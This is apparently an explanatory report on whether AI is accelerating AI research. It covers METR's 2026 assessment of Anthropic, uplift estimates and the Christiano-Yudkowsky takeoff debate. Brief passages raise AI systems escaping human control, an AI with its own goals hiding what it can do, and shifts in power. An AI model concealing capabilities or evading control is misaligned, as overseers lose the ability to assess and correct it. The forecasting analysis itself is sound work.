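Investment in AI accelerated earlier than Davidson's model assumed. He expected spending to surge once AI could readily automate about 6 per cent of tasks, and compared the surge to wartime production. According to Astral Codex Ten, he put this "wakeup" around 2034, which already looked far too late in 2023. Chan and colleagues report that AI companies are now investing more, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

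Software has also improved faster than Davidson assumed. He assumed its efficiency would double every two and a half years, which he called conservative, while the 17-month example uses an estimate of 4.5 months. Both changes shorten the time needed to cross a given gap in effective compute, but neither is evidence of how large the gap is, which was the least certain part of the model.

AI research may already have passed the 20 per cent mark in at least one company. Chan and colleagues note that, by Anthropic's own measure, AI completed 26 per cent of the company's R&D work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March. That figure is not strictly comparable with Davidson's 20 per cent, which is based on tasks weighted by economic value. The three-year prediction remains untested because no AI system can yet do all cognitive tasks.

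AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. A significant reason is that the group now expects AI to speed up research less before that point. If partial automation helps only a little, the final phase is both steeper and later, because research has to go most of the way at close to human speed. Davidson similarly found that if the difficulty of building human-level AI stays the same, making the transition two years shorter delays its end by about three years.

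### If the last tasks are the hardest

The formula gives the speed of research once AI has automated a given share of it, but not how long it takes to automate the rest. Davidson gave a 40 per cent chance that the transition would take more than five years, mainly because AI's strengths are uneven. AI does well at tasks where training data is plentiful, answers are easy to check, memory helps and mistakes do little harm. The remaining tasks will tend to lack these features. In AI research they might include choosing a direction or recognising that an encouraging result means little, which the agents in the open-ended study did badly.

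Davidson used to worry more that AI might get stuck at 90 per cent of cognitive tasks. He argues that AI able to do that much would greatly speed up AI research and attract more investment, so the last 10 per cent would not take long. But this depends on how much harder the last tasks are.

By the formula, each time AI halves the work left to people, research goes about twice as fast, provided that AI's own share of the work takes very little time. If the next halving needs the same amount of research as the last one, it takes about half as long. If it needs twice as much research, it takes about as long as the last one, and if it needs more than that, automation slows down.

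Suppose that in two cases the share of work left to humans takes eight years to fall from 100 to 50 per cent, and that each halving doubles the speed of research. In the first case, every halving needs the same amount of research, so the next ones take four years, two years, one year and so on, and AI goes from doing 50 per cent of the work to 99 per cent in under eight years. In the second, each halving needs twice as much research as the one before, so each takes eight years, and going from 50 to 99 per cent takes about 45 years.

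Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, disputed the optimistic case in an essay in his newsletter, Interconnects, about what could slow an intelligence explosion. He was responding partly to *AI 2027*, in which the acceleration starts with AI systems that can do all the coding in AI research. Lambert argued that research could accelerate at such rates only if inefficient computing and the difficulty of writing code were the only obstacles. He sees machine-learning research as messier, and doubts that progress on coding leads to better scientific reasoning and intuition.

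In a reply below the essay, a reader who thinks a rapid explosion is likely accepted part of this. *AI 2027* itself has coding systems speed up AI research only about fivefold, and the reader expected about threefold. In the formula, those speedups correspond to coding making up 80 and 67 per cent of the work, respectively. *AI 2027* reaches a much larger speedup, about 25-fold, only when AI also surpasses people at everything else in AI research.

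The reader and Lambert disagree most about how much research separates a superhuman coder from a superhuman AI researcher. *AI 2027* estimates that unaided people would need about five years to get from the first to the second, and the reader thinks three to ten years is more plausible than thirty. At three times the normal speed, five years of research takes 20 months and thirty years takes ten years, so the same modest start could lead to the final phase in under two years or only after a decade.

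As evidence, the reader noted that the field took only ten years to get from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, to GPT-4. The reader admitted that this progress relied heavily on growing computing power, so it is weaker evidence about what better ideas alone can achieve. The reader also suggested ways to train research judgement, such as having AI systems predict the results of training runs or rewarding them for ideas that improve a model. Lambert replied that the five-year figure is not well grounded. The reader agreed but knew of no better approach than guessing.

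Experiments could narrow this disagreement, but data are scarce. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if the automation of software and hardware research advances fast enough. They add that nobody has good evidence on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

### Bottlenecks that appear late

The table at the start of this section reaches 1,000 only because it assumes AI could speed up every hour of a project. Some of those hours may be spent waiting. If experiments take up 5 per cent of a project and can't go any faster, automating all the human work makes the project about 20 times faster, not 1,000. Those experiments barely affect the project's speed while people do most of the work, so this kind of limit can go unnoticed until automation is nearly complete.

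Davidson's model includes such limits. The guess in Open Philanthropy's report is that unlimited numbers of human-level AI systems, without any additional equipment, would raise economic output only about sixfold and speed up chip research about 100-fold. In software research, the scarce input is computing power for experiments. Lambert likewise thinks research speeds up mainly through more computing power, and in the exchange on Interconnects he doubts that companies would give AI researchers billions of dollars' worth of it. The reader answers that companies would do so if those researchers found efficiency gains that saved more computing power than they used. That reply is reasonable, but it assumes fast progress, and the dispute is about how likely fast progress is.

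The formula assumes that people move to the tasks AI can't do. If they don't, the early gains are even smaller. For example, if five people on a team write code and five interpret results, and AI takes over the coding, the team can work twice as fast if the programmers can learn to interpret results. Otherwise, the same five people interpret results as before, and the team is no faster.

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* predicts that wages will rise for the tasks AI cannot yet do. Higher wages would draw more people into those tasks and give companies a stronger reason to automate them. Neither effect is guaranteed to be quick, because people may need years to develop good research judgement, and a high salary does not make a task easier for AI.

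### How to read a slow start

A small overall speed-up is good evidence that part of the research process is still slow. If AI were far faster than people at its share of the work, but research as a whole went only one and a half times faster, human work and waiting would still take about two thirds of the original time. AI would then have taken over only the work that used to take the other third, however much of the code it wrote.

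But the same measurement doesn't show how fast the remainder will shrink. Both patterns of automation above reach double speed at the halfway mark, but only one ends abruptly. Jones and Tonetti found something similar when they simulated the American economy. In one version AI eventually automates every task, in another a few tasks always need people, and in a third the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. When they assumed that automation would continue roughly as it has across American business since 1950, growth rose from 2 per cent a year to only about 2.5 per cent by 2075 in all three versions. The three paths were indistinguishable for 75 years, after which growth exploded in one and fell back to a slow rate in another.

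When Jones and Tonetti instead assumed that machines throughout the economy would improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth in their model approached 10 per cent a year by 2040. Income became infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always needed people. The explosion still took about 40 years, because the tasks that held back output had to be automated first.

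These dates deserve little weight for AI research. Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. If the true rate was half what ChatGPT reported, machines' estimated advantage over people in yearly productivity growth drops from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The simulation also automates research at the same pace as the rest of the economy, so it cannot represent AI taking over AI research first and then helping to automate everything else. Coey (2026) writes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that economists expect much smaller effects than people in the AI industry largely because they see weak links as a serious constraint.

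A slow start is also not evidence that the ending will be fast. Computing power grew 100 million-fold in half a century, yet the economy kept growing at about 2 per cent a year because people went on doing the work that computers couldn't. Anyone who predicted a sudden acceleration during those decades could have explained its absence by saying that the last tasks had not yet been automated. To make such a prediction testable, a forecaster has to say in advance what should change before the final phase. The human work left in each project should shrink by a larger percentage each year, and the time spent waiting for experiments should shrink with it.

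The pace of research is a poor guide to how dangerous AI is in the meantime. Jones notes that weak links can delay AI's benefits and still make its risks arrive sooner, because damage to a single link can be very harmful. An AI system that is superhuman only at software engineering might barely speed up research as a whole, but someone could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

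## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

AI developers publish three kinds of figures about automated research, and readers often mistake one for another. The *share of work* is the fraction of a company's research and engineering that AI does. The *labour uplift* is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. The *overall acceleration* is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did in an earlier period.

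At Anthropic in 2026, AI wrote over 80 per cent of the code. Staff estimated that AI sped up their own work by a factor of about 12, while METR's best estimate of the overall acceleration was a factor of about 2. These numbers are compatible because AI can do a large share of the work without saving researchers much time, and even much faster researchers still need computing power for experiments and training.

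### The share of work AI does

By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Engineers still direct and review most of this work. The share of R&D work that Claude does with only high-level supervision is much lower, but it rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August.

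Anthropic says that the eightfold increase in code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of software errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to the job for that long, so it did not gain four years of research.

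*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the low apples in an orchard. Suppose the orchard has 80 low apples that take a person one minute each and 20 high ones that take four minutes each. A person working alone needs 160 minutes. If the robot picks all the low apples, the person needs 80 minutes for the rest. The robot has picked 80 per cent of the apples, but the harvest is only twice as fast.

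The code figures are still some evidence of uplift. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. The result depends on how strongly research output responds to more code. For example, if output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code exactly doubles output.

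OpenAI's September 2026 report on research acceleration has similar limits. The company announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can complete well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The report's headline figure was 3.1 workdays of agent labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

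A chart from the report, which Willison (2026) reproduces, shows how quickly the company's researchers adopted agents. The median researcher's use of AI cost almost nothing per day in February, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise from late July came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. However, a researcher who spends four times as much on AI does not necessarily learn four times as much.

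### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on overall acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, ending on 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

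Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the team was not unanimous.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's graph shows a recent trend of about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15.

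Models that Anthropic had not released affect the result, because METR dated each model from when most employees could use it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic estimate was about 1.7 and that newer internal models raised it to 1.9. Mowshowitz writes that one could argue from public models alone that the pace changed only once, with a jump when Mythos Preview arrived.

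The internal models make a lone jump less plausible, but they do not rule out a jump followed by a smaller acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redraws METR's graph with a jump at Mythos, the first model in a new and larger family, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. This also fits the data quite well. If this version is right, part of the year's gain was a one-time step, and the pace at the end of the year was lower than the headline figure.

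The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to decide how to put easy and hard benchmarks on one scale. If the hard ones are further apart in difficulty, a model that passes them has made more progress. When METR varied this assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

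When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the gap. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores could be the misleading ones. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow before late 2025, so some of its acceleration may be a recovery from that slow pace.

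METR relied on more than the index, but readers cannot check the rest. Under the terms of access, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was confidential and could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. METR says that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

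Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, since METR's overall conclusion does not simply follow the weakest readings of the index. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious. In August it said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its safety policy. Brinsa reports that in a private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

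These findings all concern tasks with clear instructions and answers that can be graded. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers it unclear how far the findings apply to more complex work. Much of AI research consists of well-specified tasks, so speeding them up could still contribute to the feedback loop in which AI accelerates AI research, but it would be weaker evidence about whether AI is learning to choose research directions.

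### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration under way in October. If Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before, it would have been progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR is substantially uncertain about this estimate, and thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

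METR is more confident that training compute did not grow fast enough to explain the change. In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they now try far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed.

A new training method can also speed up progress without AI doing any more of the research. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures had accelerated since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Scores for these models jumped once and then improved two to three times as fast as scores for other models. Reasoning models alone do not explain METR's result, because its baseline period already includes several of them, but they show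 how a new training method can produce an acceleration of this size.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) challenges the 80 per cent figure. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so a company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic increased this computing power in proportion to the productivity gain, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. METR's finding about training compute does not resolve this objection, because experiments are a separate use of chips.

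Part of this dispute is about what counts as caused by AI. If Anthropic ran more experiments because AI had made them worthwhile, AI caused the increase indirectly. But Tadepalli's way of counting is better for predicting a software-driven intelligence explosion. Such an explosion would have to happen with a roughly fixed stock of chips, and a company cannot keep moving chips to experiments forever.

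### From twice as fast overall to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that AI must be helping researchers about tenfold if it has doubled the overall pace. The estimate takes three steps.

Models improve because developers use more training compute and because they find better software. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to speed up by more than the total. Let *s* be the share of earlier progress that came from software and *x* how many times faster software now improves. Then:

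overall acceleration = s × x + (1 − s)

Doubling the overall pace requires an *x* of 2.5 if *s* is two thirds, or 3 if *s* is one half. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

Better software in turn depends on both researchers and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that research output follows a Cobb-Douglas formula, the case in which the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1:

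x = (labour uplift)^0.5 × (increase in experiment compute)^0.5

"Increase" here means growth beyond the old trend. If there is none, the second factor is 1 and the labour uplift must be *x* squared, which is between 4 and 9.

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the uplift has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of accelerated progress, the uplift would need to be perhaps 10, but says that substantially more or less is plausible.

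An uplift of 10 helps much more than having ten times as many staff, because ten people have to divide up the work and wait for one another. Cotra compares it to putting a researcher in a time warp, where they live through ten days for every day outside and so read, write, talk and think ten times faster.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, makes a similar calculation with slightly different numbers. Greenblatt attributes two thirds of progress to software and gives labour an exponent of 0.55, so doubling the overall pace requires an uplift of about 5.3. As he understands it, the AI Futures Project's model requires about 8. Neither figure includes Cotra's third step.

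The exponent on labour matters a great deal, and nobody has measured it well. Greenblatt thinks 0.3 and 0.7 are both somewhat plausible.

Labour uplift needed before allowing for harder ideas:

| Exponent on labour | Software 2 times faster | 2.5 times faster | 3 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

The starting figure matters just as much. If the true acceleration was 1.4, as in METR's estimate for all developers, and AI caused 80 per cent of it, software would have to improve only about 1.5 times as fast. Squaring that gives an uplift of about 2.2.

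Tadepalli's objection also lowers the estimate. Cotra's formula requires an uplift of 6.3 for software to improve 2.5 times as fast. If experiment compute also rose above its old trend by the same factor as labour, an uplift of 2.5 would be enough.

Cotra's third step could make the answer much higher. Suppose that total research effort used to triple every year, roughly what OpenAI's growth in staff and computing power implies, and that this kept software improving at a steady rate. Effort then has to grow ninefold a year to keep software improving twice as fast. Hiring and new chips still supply one tripling, so AI has to supply another. Over five months, AI therefore has to multiply total effort by about 1.6, which means multiplying labour by 2.5 if labour has to provide the whole increase. This raises the initial uplift from 4 to 10, which matches Cotra's figure.

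But if software is improving three times as fast, the same five months raise the initial 9 to about 56, far more than Anthropic's staff report. Either software has not sped up that much, or other inputs have helped, or ideas are not getting harder as quickly as the example assumes. An uplift of 10 is a reasonable guess within a range from about 2 to several dozen.

### Why people misjudge their own speed

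Cotra notes that the figure of 10 is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's employees say. Brinsa reports that in informal emoji polls on Slack in October, staff said the company's best internal model sped up their work about 12-fold on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

In an earlier informal poll, in March, 130 employees from Anthropic's research teams estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with using no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Greenblatt guessed that the uplift was about 1.55 times.

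Some of this gap comes from which speedup employees are asked to estimate. A person who finishes this week's tasks four times faster with AI may have chosen those tasks because AI is good at them. Greenblatt calls the speedup on these tasks *current work acceleration* and distinguishes it from *serial labour acceleration*, the labour uplift in Cotra's calculation. To estimate serial labour acceleration, employees have to imagine working without AI and choosing their tasks accordingly, then judge how much faster they would need to work to get equally valuable results.

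METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in its May survey on AI use. It still considers surveys a flawed complement to other evidence, mainly because people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. That month, METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR said that the sample was too small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". It agreed that the risk was low, but for other reasons. Its objections to the survey apply whether the answers make AI look weak or powerful.

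*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a randomised trial by METR, showed that developers can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, but it increased their time by 19 per cent. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20 per cent.

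That trial is now dated, and it tested the tools of early 2025 on only a narrow group of experts. METR's later data are more favourable to AI, but the experiment has become hard to repeat. Developers increasingly expected AI to help, and some avoided taking part or held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most. The later study also paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first. METR (2026) therefore thinks its newer estimate is probably a lower bound on the speedup.

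The trial shows that experts can be confident and still wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, so the agreement between 10 and 12 is much less reassuring than it looks. The trial does not show that Anthropic's staff in 2026 are slower than they think.

The polls are more useful for checking an earlier forecast. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. Staff were reporting an uplift of 4, which suggests a doubling would take about 40. By October, staff reported 12, and METR estimated that overall progress had already sped up by a factor of about 2. If both October figures are even roughly right, Anthropic greatly overestimated the uplift needed.

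### A different answer from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind examined its own progress in October 2026 and found no significant speed-up. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that the company's internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

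DeepMind and Anthropic may be at different stages. If Anthropic accelerated and other large developers did not, an estimate for the whole industry would fall between the two companies' figures, as METR's 1.4 does. DeepMind also seems to have handed less of its work to AI, although its 88 per cent and Anthropic's 26 per cent measure different things.

AI could be helping researchers even if the trend is flat. By Greenblatt's numbers, an uplift of 1.5 would make overall progress only about 17 per cent faster, which would be easy to miss on a capability index. If ideas are getting harder to find, some of AI's help may also go toward keeping progress at its old pace.

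This could explain why Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, sounded quite different a few weeks later. In an interview that The News International covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. That could be true even if progress is steady. The pace might also have changed since the October study, but an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

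### How near the loop is to sustaining itself

Even a confirmed doubling would not show whether progress will keep accelerating. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a number for AI research that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. Like *r*, this number measures the feedback from better AI against the growing difficulty of further progress. Small improvements compound only when the number is above 1.

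The number need not cross 1 at any particular level of capability, and it can't be inferred from the pace of progress. Progress can be fast while the number is below 1, for example because a company has just found a better training method. The number can also pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, just as an epidemic can be growing while cases are still few.

The assessment led Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, to expect AI to fully automate AI research much sooner than he did before. It moved him less towards expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards, because that requires three things: more capable AI has to supply more research labour, that labour has to produce more research without a matching increase in chips, and the research has to produce more capable AI.

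Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed and the third a little stronger. On the second link, he argues that a roughly twofold speed-up from labour alone rules out the strictest views of compute bottlenecks. For example, at an elasticity of 0.5, extra labour could at most double the pace of software progress, and Cotra's calculation requires more than that in most cases. But Davidson assumes that growth in computing power had not accelerated. If Tadepalli is right about experiment compute, labour did not cause all of the speed-up, and the evidence against bottlenecks is weaker.

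METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, and Davidson points out that limited compute for experiments could still become a bottleneck later.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of the whole loop by multiplying elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity when the quantity before it rises by 1 per cent. A high elasticity therefore cannot make up for another that is close to zero. They estimate that each point on Epoch's index raised research productivity by about 9 per cent, but a self-sustaining acceleration would require 15 per cent.

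They made that estimate before METR published its assessment. The newer figures allow a rough update, if a point on Anthropic's index is worth about the same as one on Epoch's. Anthropic's models gained about 17 points between March and October 2026, at a rate of 29 points a year. The uplift that staff reported rose from 4 to 12 over the same period. That is a gain of about 7 per cent per point, only half the threshold.

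If the uplift instead rose from Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 for Mythos Preview in April to Cotra's figure of 10 by October, the gain was about 14 per cent per point, just below the threshold. Combining these estimates may exaggerate the rise, since Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected an overall speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year and may have underestimated the uplift in spring as well. Both calculations also treat labour uplift as research productivity. To the extent that researchers have to wait for computing power, the loop is further from sustaining itself than either figure would imply.

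## Whether the change would be gradual or sudden

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky both think that AI could become good enough at AI research to transform the world, but they disagree about what would happen beforehand. Christiano expects several years in which AI visibly changes the economy. During that time, researchers could learn from slightly weaker systems, and governments would have obvious reasons to act. Yudkowsky thinks life could look fairly normal until shortly before AI systems escape human control, in which case people would have to do most of the preparation before they could see a clear need for it.

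### A slightly worse version first

Christiano made his case in a 2018 essay on AI "takeoff", the transition from AI that matters fairly little to AI that dominates events. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage, and the two later debated it online (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI system, someone will build a slightly worse one that has almost as large an effect. He therefore predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten summary of the dispute, notes that output now doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19 per cent a year. According to the summary, Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

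Christiano's view is known as "slow takeoff", though it is slow only compared with a sudden takeoff. He imagines AI doubling the speed of AI research, doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that. He argues that years before any system could improve itself enormously in a day, another would be able to make the same improvement in a month, and that this earlier system would already have transformed the world. He therefore doesn't believe the faster system could arrive without warning.

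Competition is important to the argument for gradual change. When few people work on a problem, a large team can leap ahead of them, which is how Christiano explains the sudden success of DeepMind's Go programs. Once companies have invested trillions of dollars in AI, someone will already have found the easy gains.

### Thresholds

Yudkowsky accepts that powerful technologies have precursors, but argues that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology may have almost none of the effect. For example, a year before Bitcoin, there was no cryptocurrency that used most of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

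He compares self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits can cause others to split. If each split causes an average of 0.999 more, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size over 10,000 generations. If the average is 1.001, the reaction grows about 22,000-fold over the same period.

A nuclear reactor changes quickly because each generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second, whereas a new generation of AI models takes weeks or months. AI research also continues below the threshold, because people keep it going. In the growth equation, when *r*, the returns to research effort, passes 1, the doubling times stop getting longer and start getting very slightly shorter. For a sudden change, *r* would have to rise well above 1 in a short time, or the time between generations would have to shrink drastically.

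Yudkowsky's other main example is human evolution. Chimpanzees and humans have very similar brains, but only humans build spacecraft. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it could easily miss a small change that would have made them much better at both. AI companies, he says, are trying to make their systems useful and would adopt such a change as soon as they found it. Yudkowsky replies that the human case still shows such changes exist, since a fairly small change to the brain made humans capable in a huge range of new fields.

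Both points can be true. Evolution shows that a jump in general ability is possible, and Christiano gives a reason to expect smaller jumps when thousands of researchers are looking for improvements.

### Economic output as a measure

Yudkowsky also doubts that economic output would reveal gradual progress. A company might have the technology for a true self-driving car years before regulators let it sell one. He notes that designing a vaccine can already take as little as a day, and that most of the delay comes afterwards. An AI system with goals of its own might also hide what it can do.

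Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, has a related objection. He cares most about when people lose most of their ability to influence the outcome, which could happen years before or after growth accelerates. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not pick up much until around 1850. The abilities that let someone seize power may differ from those that raise output. Output could therefore be a late sign of AI progress, whether that progress is gradual or sudden.

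Steady progress in a new technology can cause a sudden change in output if the technology starts as a tiny part of the economy. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* makes this argument by splitting the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose the AI part begins at 0.1 per cent of output and quadruples every year, while the rest grows by 3 per cent a year. Annual growth in total output over the first six years is then 3, 4, 7, 19, 58 and 142 per cent. Although the AI part grows at a constant rate, the first four-year doubling of total output finishes about four months after the first one-year doubling begins, which makes this a fast takeoff on a strict reading of Christiano's test.

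### What has happened since the debate

World output is still growing slowly, so Christiano's main prediction remains untested. Some of his smaller predictions have done well. He expected coding assistants to start out poor, improve gradually, and greatly speed up coding long before AI transformed the world. Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised if coding tools stagnated for five years or leapt ahead within two. So the improvement since then supports Christiano but is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky.

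Christiano also expected investment in AI to reach trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky thought this was "pretty darn prohibited" under his model, because regulation would keep AI from earning enough to attract so much money. The investment boom that Chan and colleagues describe fits Christiano's view much better.

Christiano's estimate of the income from coding AI was too low. He suggested that it might start at less than $10 million a year and then double annually, which implies at most about $320 million by 2026. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that its coding agent, Claude Code, was earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion within six months of its public release. Yudkowsky had proposed that sudden jumps in income should count in his favour, but the two never agreed on terms.

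Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records one concrete bet between him and Eliezer Yudkowsky, on whether an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, between 2022 and 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8 per cent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Yudkowsky seems to have won, although commenters on the bet were unsure whether the models met its exact terms.

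If he did, someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky about twice as much weight, since he thought the result twice as likely. Christiano cautioned that neither of them had studied the question carefully, and that it would be reasonable to barely update. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives another reason to update little. The five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. The bet was also about how soon AI would win gold, and a steadily improving system can reach the gold-medal score without a jump in ability.

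### Jumps in past technologies

Christiano and Yudkowsky both appeal to history, and each can find examples that suit him. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, is an attempt to count discontinuities more systematically. It measures each one by how many years early the advance arrives. Suppose a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. At the old rate that rise would have taken 100 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

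AI Impacts calls a discontinuity large if it represents at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out, which is a subjective judgement. Of the 38 trends the group studied, 12 had at least one discontinuity that was both large and robust, and ten events caused all of these discontinuities.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes discontinuities, or sudden jumps in a trend. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Other examples include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the George Washington Bridge and a superconductor discovered in 1987. On average, large and robust discontinuities supplied 14 per cent of the total progress in a trend.

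Jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole than in the AI Impacts sample, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain them. *A prior for technological discontinuities* estimates that about 4 in 50 technologies would show a large, robust discontinuity, and suggests even this may be too high.

One of the ten events shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but ships still held the record for crossing the Atlantic because no plane could fly that far without stopping. In 1919 a plane made the crossing nonstop, and the record speed rose about fourfold at once. Being able to fly that distance was a real threshold, as Yudkowsky would expect, but the planes had improved gradually. Grace points out that someone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted a similar jump when missiles became able to cross the ocean.

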